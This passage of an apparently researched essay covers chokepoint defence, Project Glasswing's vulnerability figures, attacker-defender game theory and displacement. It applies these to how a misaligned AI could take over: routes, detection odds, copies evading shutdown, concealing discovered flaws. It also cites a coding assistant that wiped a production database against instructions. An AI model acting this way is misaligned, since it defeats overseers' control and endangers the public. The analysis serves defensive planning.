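After the Change attack, the US health department started to map the links between healthcare companies and their suppliers. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS targets single points of failure in healthcare cybersecurity* says officials shared diagrams of these links with industry, and that the project might identify some companies as "chokepoints". Charlee Hess, who directs the department's cybersecurity work for the sector, later said officials were still developing a method. She said the attack had made them realise that other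 suppliers might pose similar risks without anyone knowing, according to CyberScoop's *HHS burrows into identifying risks to health sector from third-party vendors*.

The European Union has gone further in finance. It passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act in 2022, before either incident, and the law has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and give it to their supervisors. The three EU-level financial authorities combine the registers and look for suppliers that recur. They then decide which ones are critical by asking:

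- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- whether those firms use it for critical functions;
- how easily they could replace it.

The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data company Bloomberg and the telecommunications company Orange. One of the three authorities now oversees each supplier and can demand information, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The overseer can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using that supplier.

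This method would probably have found Change if the United States had used it in healthcare, because many hospitals and insurers would have named it in their registers. The question about replacement would also have drawn attention to the exclusivity clauses. But the first EU list did not include CrowdStrike, so an official who relied on that list alone would have missed the supplier behind the July 2024 outage.

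A register of contracts can also miss software that nobody buys. Much of the internet runs on open-source programs, which are free to use and often maintained by volunteers. A bank may depend on dozens of these programs, built into products it buys, without having a contract with any of their developers.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is an attempt to use AI to defend shared software, including open-source programs. The AI company Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic expected attackers to have similar models before long, so it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and offered it first to organisations whose software many others use.

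Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations also received access to the model, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The model reads a program's code, proposes possible flaws and often builds a working attack to test them. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The model also found a flaw in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, it found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is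 genuine.

According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

#### How Anthropic widened access

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that the first group had covered poorly. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each has a codebase where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

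This test is based on how many people depend on a supplier, so it can identify companies that a list of operators would miss. Change Healthcare would easily have met it. However, Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimates, and an attack that "affects" 100 million people could involve anything from leaked addresses to a failed water supply.

On 21 August, Anthropic widened access in a different way, by letting its business customers use a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, to scan their own code. Security companies also began to build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of these users receive a list of flaws, a suggested fix or a security alert and never instruct the model directly, which makes it harder for a criminal to use the model for attacks. Anthropic also set up a fund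 with $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and said it would move the Glasswing partners into one of them.

The August changes were partly a response to the limits of a short partner list. In June, Anthropic had written that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners are at most 0.1% of that number. That share somewhat understates their reach, because one fix at Microsoft or in Linux can protect millions of users who never see the model. But the fix protects users only after they install it, and it doesn't protect software they wrote themselves.

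#### Which failures it could prevent

The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare in 2024 logged in with a real password, so even a perfect scan of its software might not have stopped them. Multi-factor authentication would probably have helped more. Anthropic advises organisations to adopt such basic measures, which help even if a particular fix arrives too late.

An AI reviewer might have caught the problem with the CrowdStrike update, which caused software to read past the end of an area of memory. This is a common programming error, and several flaws on Anthropic's public list are of the same kind. A model that checks new code before release could therefore prevent some accidents as well as attacks.

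Glasswing also creates dependencies. If thousands of defenders rely on one company's model, they can all lose access at once. Anthropic says the US government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's private records of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to any attacker. Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each unfixed flaw, which lets outsiders check later that the details haven't changed.

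A misaligned AI that searches code for flaws could in principle withhold a few of them for its own use. Outside experts can check whether the flaws it reports are real, but it is harder to check whether it reported all the flaws it found. Defenders could have a second developer's model search the same code, although that model might miss the same flaws or be misaligned in the same way.

### Flaws found and fixes installed

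Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until several other people have acted. Someone has to confirm the flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who have to write and release a fix that doesn't break anything else. Companies that use the program in their own products then have to update those products, and their customers have to install the update.

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the open-source part of this work. By 2 November 2026, they stood as follows.

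| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fixes installed by users | not counted |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or fewer than 2% of all the possible flaws. The reported flaws are not the same set as the confirmed ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, and some of those may be false alarms. It also had not yet had time to report some of the confirmed flaws.

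Many of the missing fixes are just delayed. In May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were less than 90 days old and that it had probably missed some fixes. But it also said the system was overloaded. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Six months later, the backlog had grown. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck recorded Anthropic's totals from late August as 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes. Over roughly the next ten weeks, the models therefore found about 11,800 more possible flaws, and maintainers fixed 208. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to fix the flaws already reported to them by November, even if nobody found another.

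#### How far to trust the figures

Garrity, whose company sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, also found that Anthropic's summary gave 421 fixes, while its detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Outside reviewers were somewhat more generous in May, confirming 62.4% of the flaws that the model rated serious. The headline counts of serious flaws, which use the model's own ratings, are therefore probably too high.

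According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found many duplicates among the flaws it had reported and lowered its totals in November. Each duplicate may also have taken up some of a volunteer's time.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding them, and objected that Anthropic had not released the details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold the details of any flaw that users haven't yet fixed, because publishing them would help attackers. But the secrecy leaves outsiders with little evidence to judge the programme by.

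Still, it is hard to dispute that many of the flaws are real. Independent firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, although that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Even if only half are serious, maintainers have thousands of serious flaws to deal with.

Garrity also noticed 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them first. If different searchers tend to find the same flaws, fixing one is more likely to deprive an attacker of something useful, but an attacker may also find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

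#### Why some defenders fix flaws faster

Companies that own their code have done much better at fixing flaws than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own software without having to go through volunteers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release.

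Selective defence with AI seems to work best when the chosen organisation can both write a fix and deliver it automatically, as a browser maker can. A volunteer who maintains a small library can publish a new version but has to rely on thousands of companies to notice it.

Nobody knows how many users have installed the available fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a repair, but warns that the repair may not be widely installed. Maintainers fixed the wolfSSL flaw, for example, but many of the devices that use the library may be difficult to update. Until their owners update them, the published fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw is.

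### The outages of November 2026

Installing fixes quickly has its own dangers. From 12 November 2026, a series of outages hit the United States. Microsoft's email service failed for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide, customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

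Bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame for the US outages, according to a report in *The Washington Sun* relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Three unnamed people said organisations had hurried to repair flaws that AI models had found in their systems, and the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed those systems. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked badly installed fixes to the NSA and banking outages.

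The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Most of the organisations blamed upgrades that went wrong, which may or may not have included security fixes. The director of national intelligence said on 18 November that he had seen no sign that the outages were related. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that the causes are still unclear but that hurried fixes are likely a major factor.

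Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 170 in a month has about a 16% chance of at least one outage. With 1,400 fixes, the chance is about 75%, even if the bank tests each one as carefully as before. But several security specialists told reporters that staff were testing less, because they had so many fixes to install and knew that attackers could exploit the flaws until they did.

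Well-resourced defenders face these problems too. Bank of America had 3,000 staff working on flaws that Mythos had exposed and hired 1,000 contractors to help them. But it was among the banks that had outages, as was JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption was a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. He hoped that the number of new flaws would peak and then decline as companies fixed the underlying problems. He may be right about programs that change slowly, but companies also keep writing new code, and each new model may find flaws that the last one missed.

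An organisation that can't install every fix safely must again defend selectively, by choosing which fixes come first. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted about 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and found that attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. According to The Straits Times, he argued that defenders with limited resources need to know which flaws to fix first. A bank that repaired only the flaws known to have been exploited would avoid most of the work and have more time for testing.

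This is a sensible way to use limited staff against today's criminals, who tend to reuse attacks that work. But like CISA's choice of 100 companies, it has the weakness of relying on what attackers have already done. A capable AI could build its own attacks on some of the other 98,600 flaws, which the bank would have put at the bottom of its list.

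## Where attackers go when the best targets are defended

A bank that repairs only the flaws criminals already exploit assumes they won't switch to others. Displacement occurs when attackers move to another target, method or time because defenders have protected their first choice. It can cancel most of a strong defence's benefit, or very little of it, depending on how good the attackers' next option is.

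### A model with three targets

Suppose an attacker can strike one of three targets, worth 100, 60 and 40 to the attacker. The defender would lose the same amount if a target were hit. The attacker multiplies each target's value by the chance of success and picks the target with the highest result. With no defences, every attack succeeds, so the attacker strikes the first target and the defender loses 100.

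The defender now cuts the chance of success at the first target to 0.2. If the attacker still attacked it, the expected loss would be 20. But an attack on the second target would still cause an expected loss of 60, so the attacker switches to it.

Suppose each unit of spending lowers the chance of success at one target by 0.1, so this defence cost eight units. The first four brought the first target down to 60, level with the second. The other four achieved nothing, because the attacker could switch to the second target. The table compares other ways to spend the same eight units.

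| Units spent on each target | Worth to the attacker | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | 20, 60, 40 | 60 |
| About 2.7 each | 73, 44, 29 | 73 |
| 5.5, 2.5, 0 | 45, 45, 40 | 45 |

The last plan is the best available. It makes the first two targets equally attractive, so moving money between them would raise the loss. The third target gets nothing because, at 40, it is already less attractive than the other two. It becomes worth defending only when the budget passes about 9.3 units.

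Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analysed a more general version of this problem, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. According to Sandler and Siqueira (2008), in *Games and Terrorism*, the solution is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. They also show how a defender who treats the odds of attack as fixed can put too many resources into one site.

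### When any success wins everything

Any takeover route that works gives the attacker decisive power. A successful attack on the second-best target is therefore worth as much to the attacker as one on the best, and only the chance of success matters when choosing between them.

Suppose an attacker gets one attempt at a takeover and can choose among three separate routes, with success probabilities of 50%, 45% and 30%. The defender spends heavily on the first route and cuts its probability to 10%. The attacker takes the second route instead, so the risk of a takeover falls only from 50% to 45%. To reduce the risk to 10%, the defender has to bring the other two routes down to 10% as well, or hold a blocking set that all three depend on.

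If an attacker can try all three routes and each attempt is independent, at least one succeeds about 81% of the time. Defending the first route reduces this to about 65%. That is a bigger improvement than before, but the defender is still worse off than one facing a single attempt with no extra defences.

Defending the best route reduces risk much more if the next-best route is slow. Suppose the first route takes two months and the second takes 12. Either would work half the time without interference, but each month defenders have a 10% chance of detecting and stopping the attack. The first route then succeeds about 41% of the time and the second about 14%. Closing the first therefore cuts the risk by around two-thirds, even though the second is technically no harder.

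Most of that benefit disappears if the attacker is good at hiding. With a 1% chance of detection each month, attacks by the two routes succeed about 49% and 44% of the time. The extra ten months might still help if the defender uses them to close the second route.

A more expensive route can help in the same way, but only if the attacker can't easily raise the money.

### What attacker-defender games add

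Real targets depend on one another, and defenders often don't know what an attacker values. Researchers have built game-theory models that include these complications. They usually assume that the attacker sees the defences before choosing a target.

#### Attacks on a whole system

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, assume an attacker who knows the whole system and does as much damage as possible with limited resources. They made this pessimistic assumption because teams of military officers studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School had planned attacks on real infrastructure using only public sources, which often contained everything an attacker would need.

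In the fullest model, the defender protects some assets, the attacker strikes, and the defender then runs what is left of the system as well as possible. In a trial on a standard test grid with 69 power lines, the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could make eight invulnerable.

With no defence, the worst attack left customers short of power at a cost of $915,023 an hour. The best plan for using eight defences reduced the cost of the worst remaining attack to $421,028 an hour. It protected only two of the four lines in the original attack, and the attacker then ignored the other two, although they were still exposed. The more obvious plan, protecting all four lines and then making the best use of the remaining four defences, reduced the cost to $538,192 an hour.

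A ranked list of critical assets can mislead a planner who has money for one more defence. The planner would add the next item on the list, but the best nine assets to protect may have nothing in common with the best eight. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and bases it in the centre. With two trucks, the town might do better to base them at two sites away from the centre.

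Selective defence did well in another of the paper's examples, the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Its oil can leave by many pipelines but comes from only two storage sites, so an attacker who destroyed both sites would cut output to zero. Protecting everything within ten miles of each site preserved three-quarters of the system's capacity, no matter how many attacks hit the rest. Attackers gain much less by switching to other targets when the physical layout forces everything through a few points.

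#### When to leave a target undefended

In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) studied a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. Bier (2005), an earlier summary of the model with the same title, gives the other main assumptions: the attacker sees the defences perfectly and strikes one target, each extra dollar spent on a target buys less protection than the last, and no amount of money makes a target perfectly safe.

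In this model, the defender should often leave a target undefended, even if an attack on it would certainly succeed. This is most likely when money is short and the targets differ widely in value, as with the third target in the table.

Defending individual targets can waste money when there are too many similar ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 identical sites, an attacker will strike one, and the attack would cost $1 billion. The expected loss at each site is $1 million. Spending $2 million to protect one would be a waste even if the protection were perfect, and the attacker would probably pick another site. Bier concludes that defending individual targets is worthwhile only if the defender can concentrate on a fairly small number that attackers particularly want.

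Individual owners have different incentives from a single defender responsible for every building. Bier imagines a technology that makes a building invulnerable but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 storeys use it. If terrorists switch to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer, but society is hardly any better off. Owners who decide separately can end up competing to divert the attack to one another, and spend more in total than a single defender would.

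In the model, a defender can even make a target too secure. Suppose a monument is worth 100 to the attacker but only 10 to the defender, while a power station is worth 50 to the attacker and 100 to the defender. An attack on the power station succeeds half the time, and the defender can't reduce that rate. If an attack on the monument succeeds 20% of the time, the attacker prefers the power station and the defender's expected loss is 50. If the defender relaxes security at the monument until attacks succeed 30% of the time, the attacker chooses the monument instead, and the defender's expected loss falls to 3.

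A defender can't use this trick against a takeover, because every successful route is equally disastrous. The defender can safely neglect a route only if it is already less likely to work than the attacker's best route after all feasible defenses are in place. In the earlier example, a defender who could reduce the first two routes' chances of success only to 0.35 would have no reason to spend anything on the third, whose chance is already 0.3. But the defender would need a good estimate of the third route's chance, and may have thought about that route least.

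#### Hiding defences or announcing them

Bier found that the defender usually does better by announcing its defences, because this steers the attacker towards less damaging targets. She accepts that secrecy may be better when a defence can't be spread evenly. For example, one air marshal can't be split across ten flights, so it helps if hijackers don't know which flight has one.

Brown and colleagues give an example from the US border at Yuma, Arizona, of how secrecy can help defenders. They estimated a 4% chance of detecting someone who crossed by the best route if nothing was improved. Adding checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible, raised the chance to 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks on the infiltrator's preferred route raised it to 60%. They trusted the comparison more than the exact percentages, and warned that infiltrators would eventually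 learn about the hidden defenses.

Announcing the defences is much less useful against a takeover, because there is no harmless target to steer the attacker towards. Hiding them would be more useful, and the surprise might need to work only once. But an attacker with access to the defenders' computers might know where the hidden sensors are.

#### Measures that protect every target

Displacement happens when a defence protects some targets and not others. Powell also considered spending on border defence, intelligence or operations against terrorists, which can protect every site at once. In the takeover example, a measure that halves the chance of success on every route reduces the risk from 50% to 25%. The attacker has no reason to switch because its first choice is still its best.

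Defenders still have to compare costs. Sandler and Siqueira explain that spending is best balanced when the last dollar spent at the border does as much good as the last dollar spent on guarding sites. When there are many routes, a general measure that is only moderately effective can beat a strong defence of one route.

A defender may also be able to deter the attack. Bier adds an opportunity cost to the model, meaning whatever the attacker gives up or risks by attacking. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to an AI and the opportunity cost of an attempt is 20, perhaps because its developers would shut it down if it failed. The AI then has a reason to try only if some route has more than a 20% chance of working, so reducing every route's chance to 15% would prevent the attempt.

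This kind of deterrence is fragile. If the AI expects its developers to replace it next month anyway, it has little to lose and may accept a 15% chance of success. If it values a takeover at 1,000 instead of 100, a route with a 3% chance is enough.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

On 5 January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later examined how terrorists responded, using a database of international incidents compiled from news reports. Hijackings fell sharply, but kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes the switch as one for one, with no change in the total number of incidents.

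CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The change in the total number of attacks was not statistically significant. The website still rates tighter security as promising, because the rating is for reducing hijackings.

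This is good evidence that displacement can be large. But four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and a statistically insignificant change in the total doesn't prove that the total stayed the same. Incident counts also don't measure how much harm each attack does. A kidnapping usually puts fewer people at risk than hijacking a full airliner, so screening might have reduced the harm even if it left the number of attacks unchanged.

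Attackers who switch targets can also do more harm. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, fortified embassies faced fewer sieges but assassinations rose. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who turned from facilities to people may have attacked less often but with a greater human toll.

Attackers can switch countries as well as methods. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 480 international terrorist attacks on American interests from 1998 to 2000, only one of them on US soil. Sandler argues that the United States had deflected attacks abroad without making its interests safe. The figures fit that explanation, but many of those groups would have found it easier to attack Americans nearby regardless of security in the United States.

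Sandler also says that terrorist networks look for the government with the weakest defences and send their best team there. Places that a country leaves with ordinary protection may therefore face its most capable enemies.

### Ordinary crime moves less

Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. Of the 574 observations that could reveal displacement, 26% did. Another 27% showed the opposite, with crime also falling in places or categories that the measure didn't cover.

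Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved elsewhere. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction, so displacement usually offset only part of the benefit of these measures.

Researchers tend to look at nearby streets and similar offences, so they can miss crime that moves a long way or changes form. Still, there are good reasons to expect that only some crime is displaced. Many thieves act on an opportunity they happen to notice, know only a few neighbourhoods and have other things to do, so some give up when a car is hard to steal. Others may avoid the whole area because they don't know how far the new security extends.

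A terrorist group can pursue its goal in many ways, and it doesn't drop the goal when one method fails. This may explain why the airport studies found much more displacement. A misaligned AI that wanted power would probably be more like the terrorist group than the car thief.

### The ball-bearing raids

In 1943, American commanders thought they had found a chokepoint in the German war economy. Tanks, aircraft and guns all needed ball bearings, and factories around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. American bombers attacked the factories on 17 August and again on 14 October. On the second raid, the Americans lost about 60 bombers, roughly a fifth of the force, and didn't return for four months.

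The bombing seriously damaged Germany's bearing plants, but officials used up stocks, moved production to other sites and bought bearings from Sweden and Switzerland. Engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which examined German records after the war, found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

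Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, believed the Allies gave up too soon on bombing ball-bearing factories. He later wrote that repeated raids on all the main ones would have stopped arms production within about four months. If he was right, bearings were a chokepoint for a few months at most, and the Allies needed to hit every source before Germany could find substitutes.

The Allies attacked to deny Germany something it needed, whereas defenders against a misaligned AI would protect the assets it needs for a takeover. Either plan works only if the other side can't manage without what it is being denied.

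Defenders who have guarded every advanced weapons laboratory could overlook the substitutes available to an AI, as the Allies overlooked those available to Germany. The AI might buy an older weapon, design one that needs different materials, or gain power without a weapon. Some of these substitutes might not require breaking into anything, because people might willingly give the AI authority.

### Which findings would apply to an AI

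Any attacker that can compare its options, human or not, will prefer the best one left, and a very capable AI should be better at comparing them than a terrorist group is. Assuming that the attacker sees everything is deliberately pessimistic about terrorists, but it could be close to the truth for an AI that helps to run the systems in question.

The crime findings are the least likely to carry over to AI attackers. Displacement is partial mainly because criminals have limited skill and patience. A burglar who can defeat one kind of lock may have no idea how to commit fraud, but an AI that finds a bank's software secure could switch within minutes to forging documents or writing to the bank's staff. It wouldn't get tired or bored after the first failure. When defenders close the easiest route, they shouldn't assume that some of the danger will go away.

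The one-for-one switch after 1973 probably happened because terrorist groups had limited resources. A group with enough people and money for ten operations a year carries out about ten, whichever kind it chooses. An AI that can run more copies of itself can add new attacks without giving up the old ones, so the total may rise. It would face a similar limit only if it were short of computing power or money.

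Bier's model limits the attacker to one attack, which could be justified either because an attack exhausts the attacker's resources or because it leads defenders to find and disable the attacker. The first reason is weaker for an AI that can copy itself. The second could be stronger for an AI than for a terrorist group, because the developers could respond to one failed attempt by shutting down every copy they control. Copies running on stolen computers would survive the shutdown, and so might copies whose failed attempts looked like the work of human criminals.

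In the three-route example, this is the difference between a 45% risk after the first route is defended and a 65% risk. Defenders who can trace a failed attack to the AI behind it, and stop its other copies in time, can limit the attacker to roughly one attempt. This helps on every route, including the ones they didn't think to defend.

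## What a misaligned AI would have to control to gain power

Defenders need to know what each route to decisive power requires before they can close it. The necessity premise is the claim that every route requires at least one of a small set of assets. Several researchers have described how an AI might cause a catastrophe. Their scenarios allow only a rough test of the premise, because most of these researchers were studying something slightly different, such as human extinction or emergency response.

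### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who wrote it with Lathrop and Moon, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try.

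They judged nuclear war the least likely of their three routes to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and widely spread.

The team was more worried about pathogens. It judged that a combination of them could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that cut themselves off. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

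The third route was geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate. Carbon dioxide would not be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of some industrial gases could, because they trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. People make a greater weight of plastic each year, but the AI would have to organise production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

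Vermeer called all these scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out, but the team could not rule out extinction. It also identified four things the AI would need:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or manufacture chemicals.
3. It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
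4. It can keep going without people to support it, because it would still have survivors to kill after society collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four requirements would fail. This favours defenders, who need to deny the AI only one. If they had a 50% chance of denying each requirement, and the chances were independent, the AI would obtain all four about 6% of the time.

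But only the second requirement is an asset that somebody could guard. The first depends on how developers train the AI, and the third on its skill at deceiving people. The asset also differs by route, so securing every missile silo would not stop an AI that was making greenhouse gases.

The fourth may be the biggest obstacle for now, because people still run the power stations and chip factories that any AI depends on. That could change, and a separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

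### Why power is easier than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that the study had used the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

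In the Dutch example, the German army had already invaded and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI that could destroy a city but had nobody to govern the rest of the country would be in a weaker position. Still, the objection is right that each of RAND's four requirements becomes easier to meet if the aim is decisive power.

| To cause extinction, the AI must | To gain decisive power, it must |
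|---|---|
| want everyone dead | want power, perhaps only as a means to something else |
| control systems that can kill everyone | control enough to make resistance hopeless |
| hide or win helpers until nobody is left | hide or win helpers until people can no longer reverse the outcome |
| survive without people | survive, possibly with people still working for it |

The change in the first row matters because very few goals require killing everyone, but power is useful for almost any goal. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set out the usual argument that an AI that pursues a goal effectively will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, whatever the goal is. They rated the evidence for self-preservation in AI systems as "weakly plausible", their term for findings that point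 towards a risk but come from narrow or artificial tests.

The change in the last row removes what may be the AI's biggest obstacle, because a ruler doesn't need robots to maintain the power stations if the existing staff still turn up for work.

Nuclear weapons are also more useful for gaining power than for causing extinction. They fail as a means of extinction, but an AI might gain a lot from a credible threat to launch a few. The RAND team took seriously the possibility that an AI could get unauthorised control of nuclear systems or deceive the people with authority to use them.

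According to The Sociable, a news site, the RAND report found that AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. On this account, people would give the AI most of what it needed.

### Apollo Research's review of scenarios

The RAND team built its own scenarios, while Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected existing ones for the *Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 detailed accounts of how humans might lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost of the outcome.

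Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a large war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. Stix and colleagues then defined three degrees of loss of control:

- In a deviation, an AI causes some harm but people can easily stop it. Their examples include a coding assistant that wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything.
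- In bounded loss of control, the harm is great and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at huge cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

A cost of about $1.4 billion separates the first two. Stix and colleagues took that figure from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation.

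These cost estimates make the playbook a poor guide to decisive power. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both how severe each outcome was and how hard it would be to interrupt. An AI that took over without a fight and kept the economy growing would score close to zero on both measures, even if nobody could ever remove it. They acknowledged that cost might be an imperfect measure, and they left human disempowerment out of the review because it was too uncertain. The review therefore gives the least coverage to the outcome that matters most for the necessity premise.

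#### Limits on what an AI may do

Stix and colleagues also looked for settings where an AI failure could do severe harm and spread before anyone had time to respond. They identified critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The first two came from the scenarios, including AI 2027, a forecast in which AI takes on military coordination. They added AI research and development because of concerns that AI could speed up its own development.

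How dangerous an AI could be depends on its task as well as where it is deployed. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets, even though both are in a military setting.

Stix and colleagues advise limiting what each deployed AI can reach and what it may do there. A company might let an AI read a social media site but not post on it, or give it no way to send email. Access to cloud accounts and login details needs particular care, because an AI that can create accounts could give itself more computing power or wider access. They would rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

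This approach protects assets by restricting the AI, and it doesn't require knowing which abilities make an AI dangerous. Experts haven't settled that question, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also found. Even without an answer, a company can decide today that its billing assistant doesn't need to create cloud accounts.

But the limits work only while somebody enforces them, and they would not bind a copy running on stolen computers. Stix and colleagues don't expect the limits to last. Companies and armed forces will want the benefits of giving AI more freedom, and an advanced AI might persuade its users to grant it more. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to escape control, and only a malfunction or a misaligned goal is missing.

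### The Robot Insurgency exercise

If experts disagree about what an AI would need to gain power, officials in a crisis would have to guess. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 people did so in Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The players included serving officials, former deputy secretaries and policy analysts. In each two-hour session, they acted as the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

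The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their own. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew what their goals were.

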